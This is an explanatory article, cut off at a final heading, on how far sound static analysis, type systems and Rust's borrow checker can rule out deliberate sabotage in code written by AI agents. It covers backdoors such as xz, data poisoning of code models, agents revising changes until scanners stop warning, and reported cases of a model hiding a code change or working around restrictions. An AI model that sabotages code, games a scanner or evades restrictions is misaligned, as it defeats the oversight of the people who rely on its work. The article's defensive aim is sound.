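# Can sound static analysis catch deliberate sabotage in code written by AI agents?

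## What a sound analysis promises, and why a hostile author is a special case

Static analysis is the examination of a computer program without running it. A program called an analyzer reads the code itself, whereas a test runs the code on a few chosen inputs. Compilers use static analysis to produce faster programs, and programmers use it to find mistakes. An analysis is sound if, whenever it reports no problem of a stated kind, no run of the program can have that problem, given some stated assumptions. Most people who rely on this guarantee have honest programmers in mind, but an AI coding agent, a language model that writes and changes software largely on its own, may not be honest.

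A sound analysis can rule out whole classes of sabotage, whoever wrote the code, but only classes that someone has stated as a property, which is a precise statement about what a program may or may not do. Sabotage that breaks no stated property passes without a warning. For example, "this program never divides by zero" is a property, but "this program contains nothing malicious" is not, because it doesn't specify which runs would count as bad.

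### Why no analyzer can be exact

An ideal analyzer would warn about every program that breaks a property and stay silent about all the rest. Nobody can build one, even for division by zero, and the reason fits in five lines. The lecture slides *Program Analysis*, which adapt material by Hilton, Aldrich and Le Goues, use a function much like this:

```
int oops(program p, input i) {
    int zero = 0;
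    p(i);
    return 5 / zero;
}
```

Here p is any program and i is its input. The function runs p on i, then divides 5 by zero. If p never finishes, the division never happens. (Assume that p never divides by zero itself; any program can be rewritten to stop instead of doing so.) An analyzer that could always tell whether this function divides by zero could therefore always tell whether p finishes on i. Alonzo Church in 1935 and Alan Turing in 1936 proved that no procedure can do that for every program and every input, so no exact checker for division by zero exists.

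The same argument applies if the last line does something other than division, such as sending a password over the network. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof of the general result that no procedure can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what programs do. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. For example, a tool can check whether a file contains the word "if".

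A real analyzer must therefore fail to finish on some programs, miss some violations, or warn about some programs that have none. Sound analyzers do the last, and these mistaken warnings are called false alarms. *Program Analysis* gives a small example of how one could arise. A program replaces x by 2x + 1 if x is positive and by 1 − 4x if it is not, then divides 8 by the remainder of x divided by 2. Both formulas give odd numbers, so the remainder is always 1 and the division is safe. An analyzer that records only the range of x will find that x is at least 1, which allows a remainder of 0, so it must warn. An analyzer that also records whether x is odd or even can prove the division safe. Both analyzers are sound, but the second is more precise.

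A static analysis can approximate a program's behavior and still provide guarantees. As Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) explain in *Static Program Analysis*, an analysis with the right kind of approximation covers every possible execution, whereas tests can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none.

Rice's theorem helps a saboteur less than it may seem to. The theorem rules out a tool that answers correctly about every program, but a project does not have to accept every program. The project can reject any code the analyzer fails to clear and leave the author to rewrite it in a plainer form. As a result, honest authors will sometimes have to rewrite code that was fine.

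### Sound tools and bug finders

Astrée, a commercial tool, and Eva, part of the open-source Frama-C platform, are sound analyzers for C programs. Both look for run-time errors, meaning operations with no valid result, such as reading outside an array or dividing by zero. Their makers claim that a clean report rules those errors out, under listed assumptions. *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (Black, 2017) sets out the criteria that NIST, the US standards institute, drew up for testing such claims.

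Most static tools that programmers use at work are bug finders, which report likely faults but guarantee nothing about the code they don't flag. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes the building of Coverity, one of the best-known commercial examples. Coverity was designed to find as many errors as possible with few false reports, not to verify that none remained. Where a construct led to too many false reports or made the analysis too complicated, the tool could skip a statement, a function or a whole file. By the end of 2009, about 700 customers had licensed it, with more than a billion lines of code among them. Commercial pressure also favors this design. According to *Program Analysis*, Google recommends that fewer than one in ten of an analyzer's warnings be false, because developers turn off tools that do worse.

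Semgrep, a popular scanner that matches code against patterns, is also a bug finder. Its documentation disclaims any guarantee of soundness and tells users to expect both false alarms and missed problems. Semgrep makes "reasonable" assumptions where a sound analysis would have to assume the worst. It ignores the effects of functions like eval, which run text as code, and treats unsupported constructs as if they were absent.

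Buyers can misunderstand the word "sound." Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* warns that some people call a tool sound when every fault it reports is real, which is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning. Computer scientists call such a tool complete, and it may still miss almost all the faults in a program.

### What changes when the author is hostile

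Programmers make honest mistakes without regard to which tool will scan the code, so a bug finder's record on past mistakes is a fair guide to how well it will catch future ones. A saboteur can choose different kinds of bugs, including ones the tool is likely to miss, so that record may not predict how well it catches sabotage.

Let P(b) be the probability that an honest author makes mistake b, and let c(b) be 1 if the tool catches b and 0 if it does not. The measured detection rate is an average, the sum of P(b) · c(b) over all mistakes. Against an author who knows the tool and picks b on purpose, the relevant number is the smallest value of c(b), which is 0 if one harmful variant gets past the tool, even when the average is 90%. For a sound analyzer, c(b) is 1 for every violation of the property it checks, so the average and the minimum over those violations are the same, regardless of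 who chose b or why.

An AI agent that works inside a project's repository can often see which scanner the project uses, run it, and revise its change until the warnings stop. Honest agents routinely do this. Human reviewers are a weak backup to the scanner. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) reports that programmers in open competitions have shown that malicious source code can look benign to its readers.

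Bug finders may still catch some sabotage, because not every saboteur is skilled or careful. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, analyzed eleven real cases, several of them in home routers. Every one had an explicit trigger that an analyst could find in the code, typically a comparison with a fixed string, and a scanner with the right rule might well flag that. But people had already found these backdoors, mostly by laborious manual work, so they provide little evidence about backdoors that remain undiscovered.

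False alarms are one of two weak points that a sound tool has against a hostile author. The guarantee depends on a clean report, so it doesn't cover a spot in the code where a person has dismissed a warning. Bessey and colleagues found that users tend to label any message they find confusing as false. When the author is honest, that habit occasionally lets a bug through, but a saboteur needs only one real violation among the warnings that people have learned to dismiss.

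The other weak point is the assumptions. The manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness*, by a group of program-analysis researchers, says they know of no realistic whole-program tool that avoids deliberately unsound choices. A typical analysis has a sound core but leaves out a few awkward language features. For example, a JavaScript tool may assume that eval does nothing, though few large JavaScript programs manage without it. The manifesto calls such tools "soundy" and defends them, arguing that many uses, including security analysis, can tolerate the gaps. That is reasonable for security holes that programmers leave by accident, but much harder to accept when a saboteur can read the list of omitted features. The manifesto's demand that toolmakers state their omissions openly holds up better, since a defender can then forbid those features or check them by other means.

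### Sabotage, backdoors and honest bugs

Sabotage is a deliberate change that makes software harmful or wrong while it appears to do its job. A backdoor is sabotage that lets someone gain access or cause an effect that the software's owner did not intend. An accidental bug can do the same damage. AI companies sometimes use "sabotage" differently. In a report on its own systems, Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, defined "sabotage risk" as the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. That definition covers much more than code but excludes small harms.

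Thomas and Francillon divide a backdoor into four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. For example, a backdoored login routine might compare the password with a fixed string before it does the proper check. The network connection is the input source, and the comparison is the trigger. The payload is just the jump past the proper check, and the privileged state is the logged-in session.

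Thomas and Francillon then ask who knows about these parts. The developer knows about a backdoor but the user does not expect it, whereas neither expects an accidental vulnerability. The difference is therefore what the developer knew, and the analyzer can examine only the program. Sometimes the code shows that the developer acted deliberately, since nobody adds a master password by accident, although manufacturers often explain such passwords as leftover debugging aids. A buffer overflow, where input longer than the space set aside for it overwrites neighbouring memory, is harder to classify. If the developer put it there on purpose, Thomas and Francillon call it a deniable backdoor, and it is technically indistinguishable from an accident. The project's change history may show who added the line and when, but people must judge whether that person had a good reason.

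*Program Analysis* reprints an example from code that Apple once shipped. The code checks a server's signature when a secure connection starts, and it repeats an instruction to jump to the end of the function. The first copy runs only if an earlier step has failed, but the second runs unconditionally, so the function skips the remaining checks and returns the code for success. The slides treat this as a bug, and nothing in the text suggests otherwise, but a saboteur could have written the same line.

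Veracode's *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* (2007) says that scanning is limited because no program can determine the intent behind application logic. A defender can still check for a flaw without knowing the intent. The software's owner wants forged signatures rejected whether the flaw came from malice or a bad merge, and a property that forbids accepting them covers both cases. Intent matters later, when someone has to decide whether to trust the author's other work.

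What does matter is how hard it is to write the effect down. Brechelmacher, Ničković and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Property Monitoring for Backdoor Detection*, leave intent to forensics and the law and try to state only the absence of a backdoor. Their starting point sounds complete. At every moment, for every user and every resource,

access(user, resource) ⇒ permission(user, resource),

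or in words, nobody gets privileged access without permission. To check this on a real program one has to say what counts as access and what counts as permission. For sshd, the program that handles remote logins on many Linux machines, they first chose the obvious reading: the function that runs a user's commands may start only after the authentication function has finished successfully.

That property misses the xz backdoor of 2024, the most famous recent backdoor in this place. Someone working under a pseudonym had planted code in a compression library that sshd could load. The code passes the attacker's commands to the system shell during authentication, so the function that the property mentions never starts. Counting the shell call as a form of access fixes the property. Brechelmacher and colleagues then tried to improve it again by monitoring a supposedly more trustworthy component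 instead of the authentication function, but the new version raised false alarms about ordinary password logins. They check their properties while the program runs, partly because the xz code was hidden in a binary file and not in the library's source. A static analyzer would still need the same statement of what to forbid, and the first version, written by specialists who already knew about the attack, did not cover it.

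### Why an agent's code may be untrusted

Code from an AI agent warrants caution for three separate reasons, and only the last requires anything like ill will in the model.

While it works, an AI agent reads text from sources such as bug reports, web pages and the documentation of third-party libraries. The language model receives this text alongside the user's instructions. An attacker who can write to any of these sources can plant instructions that the agent may follow. If it does, the hostile author is an outsider, and the agent's owner may see only a plausible change to the code.

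An attacker can also poison the training data. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, studied an attack that replaces secure code samples with insecure ones that do the same job, leaving the descriptions unchanged. A model trained on the mixture writes normal code for most requests and vulnerable code for the kind of request the attacker chose. The attack needs no trigger word, so a defender has little to search for. Improta poisoned three code models and tried three ways of finding the bad samples. Two looked for statistical oddities in the models' internal representations, and the third ran Semgrep over the training set. All three methods struggled, and Semgrep missed poisoned samples and flagged clean ones. The models were small by current standards (two had around 220 million parameters), so the result is better evidence about the detectors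 than about how easily one could poison a leading agent today.

Finally, a model may act on aims of its own. Anthropic calls it "agentic misalignment" when a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions, and its case studies include a model hiding a code change. Anthropic's risk report centred on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a corresponding threat in which an AI with powerful access inside an organization tampers with that organization's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. People disagree about how likely this is. Anthropic argued in its 2025 report that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of this kind.

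Models do sometimes depart from what their operators want in milder ways. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and had sometimes worked around a restriction to get data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and none of the four kinds of behaviour it lists is sabotage of code. But a model that works around a restriction on a website might also work around a security check in the code it is editing, without intending harm.

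## How an analyzer proves that run-time errors cannot happen

Freedom from run-time errors is the easiest property to state, because it does not depend on what a program is for. Reading outside an array is an error whether a C program controls an aircraft or sorts photographs, and the C standard defines which operations are such errors. Industry has also used sound analyzers longer for this property than for any other, and much of that work has been on aircraft software.

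### Undefined behaviour

The C standard does not define the result of many run-time errors. It calls this undefined behaviour and allows the compiler to produce anything for a program that runs into it. A Java program raises an error when it tries to read outside an array, but C compilers leave out the check to save time and optimize on the assumption that the error never happens.

In 2012 the computer scientist John Regehr held a contest for the strangest consequences of undefined behaviour. One of the two winning entries was a function that stores the running totals of the array a in the array pfx. The original packs most of its work into one terse line. Written out as a plainer loop, it does this:

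```
int a[32], pfx[32];

void prefix_sum(void) {
  int i = 0;
  int total = a[0];
  while (i < 32) {
    pfx[i] = total;
    i++;
    total += a[i];
  }
}
```

The arrays have 32 elements, numbered 0 to 31. At the end of each pass through the loop, the function adds 1 to i and then adds a[i] to the total. On the last pass i becomes 32, so the function reads a[32], which does not exist. GCC, one of the main C compilers, removed the test that ends the loop, and the compiled function ran until it crashed. A reviewer might have called the extra read harmless, because the function never uses the total afterward. GCC probably removed the test because a valid program never reads a[32]. In a valid program, then, i never reaches 32, and the test i < 32 always succeeds.

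Regehr picked winners whose results he would not have expected even with a complete understanding of the code. Such surprises make undefined behaviour attractive to a saboteur, because a reviewer can read every line correctly and still be wrong about what the program will do. Some entries in the Underhanded C Contest, a competition in writing innocent-looking malicious code, rely on memory errors for this reason.

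Compilers have improved a little since then. *Revisiting Two Examples of Undefined Behavior* (Uecker, 2025) found that GCC now warns about the contest entry, but Clang, its main open-source rival, still does not. Such warnings are a form of bug finding, so their absence does not prove that a program is free of errors.

### Computing with intervals

Astrée and Eva are based on abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. The analyzer computes with sets of possible values, so one calculation covers all runs. *The Eva Abstract Debugger* (Massart, 2026) contrasts the single value an ordinary debugger shows, such as x = 7 at some line on one run, with an abstract value such as x ∈ [0, 10], which covers every value x can have at that line on any run.

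Intervals are a convenient kind of set because two numbers describe each one. As the analyzer works through the program, it keeps an interval for every variable and updates it using a rule for each kind of statement. If x is in [0, 10], then after x = x + 1 it is in [1, 11]. The analysis is sound because every rule must produce an interval that includes all the values the real program could compute, even if the interval is wider than necessary.

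A test narrows the interval. Inside "if (x < 5)", the interval [0, 10] for x shrinks to [0, 4], and on the other branch it becomes [5, 10]. Where two branches meet again, the analyzer joins their intervals by taking the smallest interval that contains both. If x is in [0, 3] at the end of one branch and in [10, 12] at the end of the other, the join is [0, 12]. This includes the values 4 to 9, which can never occur there, so the analyzer has lost some precision, but it has not left out any possible value.

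Loops are harder because the analyzer may be unable to determine how many passes the program will make. It analyzes the loop body repeatedly, each time joining the values from the end of the body with those at the top, until another round adds nothing new. Any pass that starts with values in the resulting interval then also ends with values in it, so by induction the values stay in the interval however many passes the program makes.

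Done naively, this could take as many rounds as the real loop makes passes, and some loops never end. Analyzers therefore use a shortcut, widening. *A Few Graph-Based Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* gives the classical rule for intervals, where [a, b] is the old interval and [c, d] the new one:

[a, b] ∇ [c, d] = [a if a ≤ c, otherwise −∞; b if b ≥ d, otherwise +∞]

A bound that is still moving outward jumps straight to infinity. An interval has only two bounds, and each can jump only once, so the calculation has to end. But the resulting interval may be much too wide. *Abstract Fixpoint Computations with Numerical Acceleration Methods* (2010) describes the usual remedy, a list of thresholds where a moving bound stops on its way to infinity, and adds that it is hard to know in advance which thresholds to include.

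Once the intervals stop changing, the analyzer uses them to check every operation that could cause a run-time error. An array index must lie within the array, a divisor's interval must not contain 0, and the result of an addition must fit its type. If every value in the interval is safe, no run can cause the error at that point. Otherwise the analyzer raises an alarm.

### The prefix-sum function, step by step

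For the function above, the calculation goes as follows.

| Point in the program | Interval of i | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the loop, first round | [0, 0] | |
| After the test i < 32 | [0, 0] | pfx[i] is safe |
| After i++ | [1, 1] | a[i] is safe so far |
| Back at the top, joined with [0, 0] | [0, 1] | the upper bound has moved |
| After widening | [0, +∞) | |
| After the test i < 32 | [0, 31] | pfx[i] is safe |
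| After i++ | [1, 32] | a[i] may read a[32]: alarm |
| Back at the top, joined with [0, 0] | at most [0, 32] | inside [0, +∞), so the analysis stops |

Widening discarded the upper bound, but the loop's test immediately restored it. The two arrays are the same size and the function indexes both with i, but only one access is faulty, because i increases between them.

Cuoq (2012) ran Eva's predecessor on the contest entry and described the result in *Results are in*, a post on the Frama-C blog. The analyzer raised one alarm, "accessing out of bounds index [1..32]", and gave the condition that would make the read safe, which is that i is less than 32.

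To get this alarm, Cuoq had to specify prefix_sum as the starting point of the analysis. The default is main, where C programs normally begin. This file has no main and nothing in it calls prefix_sum, so by default the tool treated the function as code that never runs and reported no error in it, which is logically correct because such code can do no harm. A clean report therefore covers only the code that the program can reach from the specified starting points. A library may have hundreds of these, and the defender has to include them all.

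The result also depends on the starting values. C fills global arrays such as `a` with zeros before a program begins. If an analysis starts at `prefix_sum` with those zeros, it cannot warn that the total might overflow after another function has filled the array with large numbers.

### When intervals lose a relation between variables

A separate interval for each variable cannot record how two variables depend on each other. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the page of the Paris group that created Astrée, has a small example, here cut down to its core:

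```
B = (X == 0);
if (!B) {
  Y = 1 / X;
}
```

X can be any whole number from 0 up. B is 1 if X is zero and 0 otherwise. The code divides by X only if B is 0, so it never divides by zero. An analyzer that uses only intervals starts with B in [0, 1] and X in [0, max], where max is the largest number X can hold. Inside the "if", it can narrow B to 0, but it doesn't track how B relates to X. Its interval for X therefore still includes 0, and it raises a false alarm.

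Astrée tracks the link between B and X and raises no alarm. But it can't do this for every combination of variables, because control software may have thousands of true-or-false variables, and n of them have 2ⁿ possible combinations of values.

Octagons record some relations with less computation. They limit the sum or difference of two variables, as in x − y ≤ 5. *The Octagon Abstract Domain* applies them to a program that simulates random walks. The variable a starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 on each of m passes, and the program then uses a to index an array that runs from −m to m. The index is always valid, because a cannot move further than m from 0 in m steps. With intervals alone, widening makes both bounds of a infinite. With octagons, the analyzer derives −i + 1 ≤ a ≤ i − 1 at the start of pass i, which lets it prove that the final array access is safe.

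Miné writes in *AstréeA* that Astrée's developers began with a fast, coarse interval analyzer and added more precise methods one at a time, including one invented for digital filters, and that each method removed a large group of related false alarms.

Rewriting the code is the other way to remove a false alarm. In the example with B and X, replacing "if (!B)" with "if (X != 0)" keeps the program's behavior the same and lets the analyzer prove the division safe using intervals alone. For Airbus in the 2000s, changing the analyzer was often more practical than changing thousands of lines of flight software. When an AI agent has just written the code, rewriting it is probably less work than changing the analyzer.

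### NIST's test of Astrée and Frama-C

A tool built on a sound method can still be faulty. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes that researchers usually prove soundness by hand. This leaves room for mistakes in the proof and bugs in the implementation. The main public check on Astrée and Eva is the Ockham part of SATE VI, NIST's sixth exercise in testing static analysis tools.

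The test had three criteria, which Black summarized at a NIST workshop in September 2019. The tool's makers had to claim that it was sound. The tool had to produce findings for at least 75% of the relevant sites, meaning places in the code where a fault could occur. A single wrong finding disqualified the tool. A finding is a definite statement that a site is faulty or not faulty, so a missed fault counted as a wrong finding. False alarms did not count as wrong, because NIST accepted them as a way of answering "I don't know."

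The test programs came from Juliet 1.3, a collection originally developed at the US National Security Agency. Its C part has 38,802 test cases of about 200 lines each. Each case contains one function with a deliberate fault and at least one without it, and an answer key lists where the faults are. Black reported at the workshop that NIST had considered 19,142 buggy sites and extracted 46,651 warnings, and that both Astrée and Frama-C had passed.

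The final figures differ slightly. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) counted 18,954 buggy sites for Astrée and 18,826 for Frama-C with Eva in *SATE VI Report*, and processed 78,372 warnings in all. Neither tool missed a site that NIST held it responsible for. *Astrée satisfies NIST's sound-analysis criteria*, published by AbsInt, which sells Astrée, also gives 18,954 out of 18,954.

The tools were more reliable than the answer key. The first comparison of a tool's findings with the key almost always produced thousands of mismatches. Delaitre and colleagues investigated and found thousands of mistakes in the key. For example, it still listed 72 faults that someone had already corrected in the code. In 38 other test cases, the supposedly correct function contained an error.

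Other mismatches came from different definitions of a fault. In some test cases the program copies too much data into one field of a structure (a group of variables stored together), and the excess overwrites the next field. Astrée raised no alarm, apparently because the data stayed within the structure as a whole, and NIST removed these cases from the comparison. That was fair to the tool, but a saboteur might want to overwrite the neighbouring field, so a defender needs to know exactly how the tool defines each error. NIST also left out some groups of tests, including all the C++ cases for Astrée, which did not yet support the language. For Frama-C, it left out a group built around a notoriously unsafe input function that the tool's library did not model properly.

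The result is weaker evidence about false alarms. NIST never worked out the full list of sites, so it couldn't calculate whether either tool met the 75% criterion and could only say that it believed so. AbsInt says that passing requires a low rate of false alarms, but NIST did not measure that rate. *Frama-C/Eva in SATE VI with Juliet 1.3* (Maroneze, 2018) reports 44,668 correct results, 751 false alarms and no missed faults from the Frama-C team's own run of Juliet.

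AbsInt also points out that only two of at least four tools satisfied the criteria, but the others did not necessarily fail. Maroneze (2019) wrote in *SATE VI Workshop* that details of the other tools were still under discussion, and Black said that NIST had installed one of them but had not had time to run it and analyze the results.

Juliet's faults are synthetic, which is the most important limitation for the question of sabotage. They sit in small programs made for testing, and nobody tried to hide them. Static tools generally do much worse on real code. In another part of SATE VI, the participating tools found on average only 10% of the buffer errors in Wireshark, a large program for inspecting network traffic. NIST did not test the soundness of Astrée or Eva on any program like Wireshark.

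The main reason to trust a sound analyzer against a hostile author is how it works, and the NIST result is evidence that two teams implemented the method carefully. Misleading names and comments don't affect the intervals the analyzer calculates. A saboteur can make the code so convoluted that the intervals become too wide to rule out an error, but the analyzer then raises an alarm, whereas a bug finder may well report nothing.

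### The sabotage this excludes

Maroneze lists 29 categories of fault in Juliet that Eva handles. They include reading or writing outside a buffer, integer overflow, division by zero, using memory after freeing it, freeing the same memory twice, and using variables that were never set. If a sound analyzer with the right settings reports nothing, the program contains none of the errors the analyzer covers. A saboteur therefore can't have hidden a buffer overflow that lets a long message overwrite other data, or an integer overflow in a length calculation that defeats a later size check.

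This covers most of what Thomas and Francillon call deniable backdoors. With these, it is hardest to prove that the author planted one on purpose, but a sound tool can rule them out more easily than most other backdoors.

The analyzer rules out only the errors on its list. Eva's predecessor, for example, did not warn about every invalid calculation with pointers (variables that hold memory addresses). Cuoq explained that such warnings would have been correct but too many programs would have triggered them. The tool did warn when a program compared the resulting pointers, which is more often dangerous. Juliet also contains security faults that cause no run-time error, such as using RSA encryption without the padding it needs. Maroneze puts these faults outside Eva's scope.

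### What it costs

A sound analyzer needs a precise description of the machine and the compiler. It must be told, for instance, whether an int has 32 or 64 bits and whether the code depends on a particular layout of data in memory. The 2011 C standard leaves so much open that the term "implementation-defined" occurs in it almost 200 times. Even for tiny programs, Delaitre and colleagues spent three or four full days experimenting, reading and getting advice from the toolmakers before the tools reported the errors they were interested in.

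In *Astrée* (2007), Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris described analyzing a real program with about 200,000 lines of C and over 10,000 global variables. Before first running the Astrée analyzer, they rewrote or removed some assembly-language functions, specified the range of every input, and set an upper limit on the number of passes through the main loop. They also wrote substitutes, called stubs, for built-in functions such as sine. The stub for sine specified only that the result lies between −1 and 1.

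Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. Many came from one piece of code that occurred throughout the program. Each time data passed through it, the computed intervals grew by a factor of 200 or more, until they reached the largest numbers the machine could represent. The engineers extracted a small example and sent it to Astrée's developers, who found that the analyzer was widening too often. They added an option to widen less often, which reduced the count to 327. The next group of alarms came from a function that interpolates between values in a table, and the engineers had to repeat the process with another small example.

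They could not skip any of this, because one real error can hide others. Delmas and Souyris illustrate the problem with a few lines in which i can be anything from 0 to 10:

```
int t[4];
int x = 1;
int y;
t[i] = 0;
y = 1 / x;
```

Astrée warns about t[i], since the array has only four elements, but not about the division. An invalid write could have any effect, so Astrée assumes that the program stops there if i is greater than 3, and it analyzes the rest of the program with i in [0, 3]. On a real machine, the program may continue, and the write could overwrite x with 0, causing the division to fail.

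If a reviewer wrongly dismisses the alarm about t[i], the guarantee is therefore lost for that line and everything after it. By the same rule, after the alarm in prefix_sum, the analyzer would assume that i is at most 31. Under that assumption the loop never exits, so the analyzer would treat any code after it as unreachable. With an untrusted author, the safe policy is to accept nothing until every alarm is gone or proved false.

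Massart calls telling a real problem from a false alarm "often a long and tedious exercise." According to AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis*, general-purpose analyzers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even at 1%, a program with 100,000 operations would have 1,000 false alarms, and a reviewer could easily miss one real fault among them.

### The largest programs, and the tools in 2025 and 2026

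Astrée had its first big success in November 2003, when it automatically proved that all 132,000 lines of the Airbus A340's primary flight control software were free of run-time errors. The proof took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Astrée's developers later eliminated every false alarm on a family of Airbus control programs of up to a million lines, according to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012).

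The research version AstréeA analyzed aircraft programs of more than 1.5 million lines in which about a dozen threads (tasks that run side by side) share memory. The analyzer has to allow for every order in which the threads might take turns. An early version raised tens of thousands of alarms, and Miné reported that later work reduced this to around a thousand. With that many alarms left, the tool has proved most of the operations safe but has not yet proved the whole program free of run-time errors.

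All of these are embedded programs, which run inside a machine and follow strict coding rules. For most of this work, Astrée did not accept recursion (functions that call themselves) or memory that a program requests while it runs, both of which are common in ordinary software. The current version handles more, and Astrée has supported C++ since 2020. However, AbsInt warns that heavy use of the language's more dynamic features may lead to unsatisfactory results, and it recommends a simpler rule checker for less critical C++ code. Most of what AI agents write is closer to ordinary software than to flight control, and much of it is not in C or C++.

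Development continues on both tools. AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* lists more precise octagons and a plugin for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. Frama-C's *Latest News* reports that version 31 brought analysis of multi-threaded programs into the open-source release and version 32 added checks on pointer alignment. Massart built an interactive debugger for Eva that lets a user pause the analysis, step through it and trace an alarm back to its source. The Frama-C team planned to include it in the following release.

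AI is also starting to take over some of the setup. The April 2026 version of another commercial analyzer, from the French company TrustInSoft, adds what the company's *AI and Formal Guarantees* (2026) calls AI-powered automation, while keeping the analyzer's mathematical guarantees. AI can now write the stubs and the test drivers (the small programs that call the code under analysis). People previously had to write these by hand, according to Compare the Cloud's *TrustInSoft adds AI-generated test scaffolding and Rust support to its formal verification*.

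This could make sound analysis practical for many more projects, but the analyzer assumes without checking that the stubs are correct. If the stub for a function specifies a result between −1 and 1 and the real function can return 50, the proof is invalid for any code that uses the result. The agent that wrote the program should therefore not write the stubs unless someone else checks them.

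## What type systems and memory-safe languages rule out

A project has to install and configure Astrée or Eva, but languages such as Rust, Java and Haskell include a sound analysis, the type system, which runs every time a programmer compiles. The type system gives each expression a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and its rules determine which combinations of types the compiler accepts.

### A rule, a rejected program and a theorem

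Many typed languages have a rule like this for choosing between two expressions:

if c has type bool, and a and b both have type T, then "if c { a } else { b }" has type T.

The type bool has two values, true and false. No other rule gives this kind of expression a type, so the compiler rejects the program if c is anything but a bool. This Rust function breaks the rule:

```
fn is_root(mut uid: u32) -> bool {
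    if uid = 0 { true } else { false }
}
```

The author has written `uid = 0` instead of `uid == 0`, which sets `uid` to 0 instead of comparing it with 0. In Rust, an assignment has the type `()`, which carries no information and is not `bool`, so it can't be used as a condition and the function does not compile.

C compilers accept an assignment used as a condition. Wheeler describes an attempt in 2003 to plant one in the Linux kernel. The line appeared to check whether the caller was user 0, the all-powerful root account, but it would have made the caller root. GCC can warn about such assignments, but not when they have their own pair of parentheses, as this one did. Rust rejects them with or without the parentheses.

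A type system is sound if the programs it accepts never perform certain meaningless operations, such as calling a number as if it were a function. The usual proof follows a 1994 paper by Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen. Write e : T for "expression e has type T" and e → e′ for one step of computation. The proof then needs two facts:

- Progress: if e : T, then e is a finished value or e → e′ for some e′.
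- Preservation: if e : T and e → e′, then e′ : T.

Progress means that a well-typed program is not stuck on a meaningless operation, and preservation means that it is still well typed after its next step. It follows by induction that the program never gets stuck. But the theorem covers only the operations that the language's designers counted as meaningless. Division by zero is usually not one of them, because designers treat the error it raises as a legitimate result.

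Type systems raise false alarms too. The expression `if true { 1 } else { "one" }` always gives 1, but Rust's compiler rejects it because the two branches have different types. Programmers can dismiss an alarm from Astrée but not a type error, because the compiler produces no program until the error is gone.

### Ownership and borrowing in Rust

Rust is a language for work that programmers used to do in C, such as writing operating systems and browsers. Java programs rely on a garbage collector, which finds and frees unused memory while the program runs. Rust has no garbage collector, so its compiler has to work out in advance when the program can free each value.

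Every value in Rust has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Assigning the value to another variable normally moves it, and the compiler then rejects any further use of the old variable. Code can also borrow a value through a reference. At any moment, a value may have several read-only references or a single reference that permits changes, but not both, and no reference may outlive the value. The part of the compiler that enforces this is the borrow checker. It rejects these lines:

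```
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);
println!("{}", first);
```

Here v is a list that can grow, and first is a reference to its first element. If the list has no room for a fourth element, push copies the whole list to a larger block of memory and frees the old block. The variable first would then point to freed memory, and the last line would read it. This bug, called a use after free, is a common source of security holes in C. The borrow checker rejects the program because push changes v while first is still in use. It does not work out whether the list has room.

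The same restriction prevents data races, in which two threads access the same memory at once, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing coordinates them. It prevents them because if one thread can change a value, no other thread has a reference to it.

Rust's compiler usually cannot prove that an array index is valid, so it adds a check that runs with the program. A direct Rust translation of the prefix_sum function compiles, but on its last pass it stops with an error, called a panic, instead of reading a[32]. Eva would have reported the fault before anyone ran the program. In Rust, a saboteur can't use the fault to read or overwrite neighbouring memory, but can still use it to stop the program.

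### What safe Rust allows

Rust's designers do not count panics, endless loops or wrong results as unsafe. A safe function can report that a signature is valid before it has finished checking, as Apple's code did. It can also delete the user's files or pass an attacker's commands to a shell, because the standard library provides safe functions for both. Integer overflow also counts as safe, and in an optimized build a sum that is too large wraps around to a small number by default. If the program uses that number as an index, the bounds check still protects memory, but Rust has no similar check for an account balance.

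Code written in safe Rust can also leak secrets, for instance by writing a password to a log. Rust's ordinary types do not record which data is secret, though researchers have built type systems that do. Safe Rust does prevent leaks caused by reading past the end of a buffer, which is how the Heartbleed bug of 2014 exposed the memory of web servers.

### Unsafe code and what a reviewer gains from a list of it

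Some jobs, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the borrow checker cannot verify. A programmer puts these in a block marked "unsafe", where the code may follow raw memory addresses. Calls to functions in other languages normally need such a block too, because Rust's compiler cannot inspect a C library and relies on the programmer's description of its types. A cast that reinterprets the bytes of one type as another also needs one. In each case the programmer, rather than the compiler, is responsible for showing that the code is safe, so if the programmer is the suspected saboteur, the guarantee depends on trusting the suspect.

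If a Rust package has `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top, the compiler will reject every unsafe block in it. A project that needs a few unsafe blocks can list them and have someone sign off on each. In C, almost any line that uses a pointer or an index could contain a memory error, so reviewers have no comparable list.

The ban does not cover the libraries the package uses, many of which contain unsafe code. The list can also miss changes that break memory safety. Rust's growable array type, `Vec`, stores its own length and capacity, and the unsafe code inside it relies on those numbers. Someone could make that code write outside its memory by changing the line that updates the capacity, without touching an unsafe block. A reviewer who looks only at changes to unsafe blocks would miss this. It is safer to treat the whole module around an unsafe block as sensitive.

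### The RustBelt proof and the known holes

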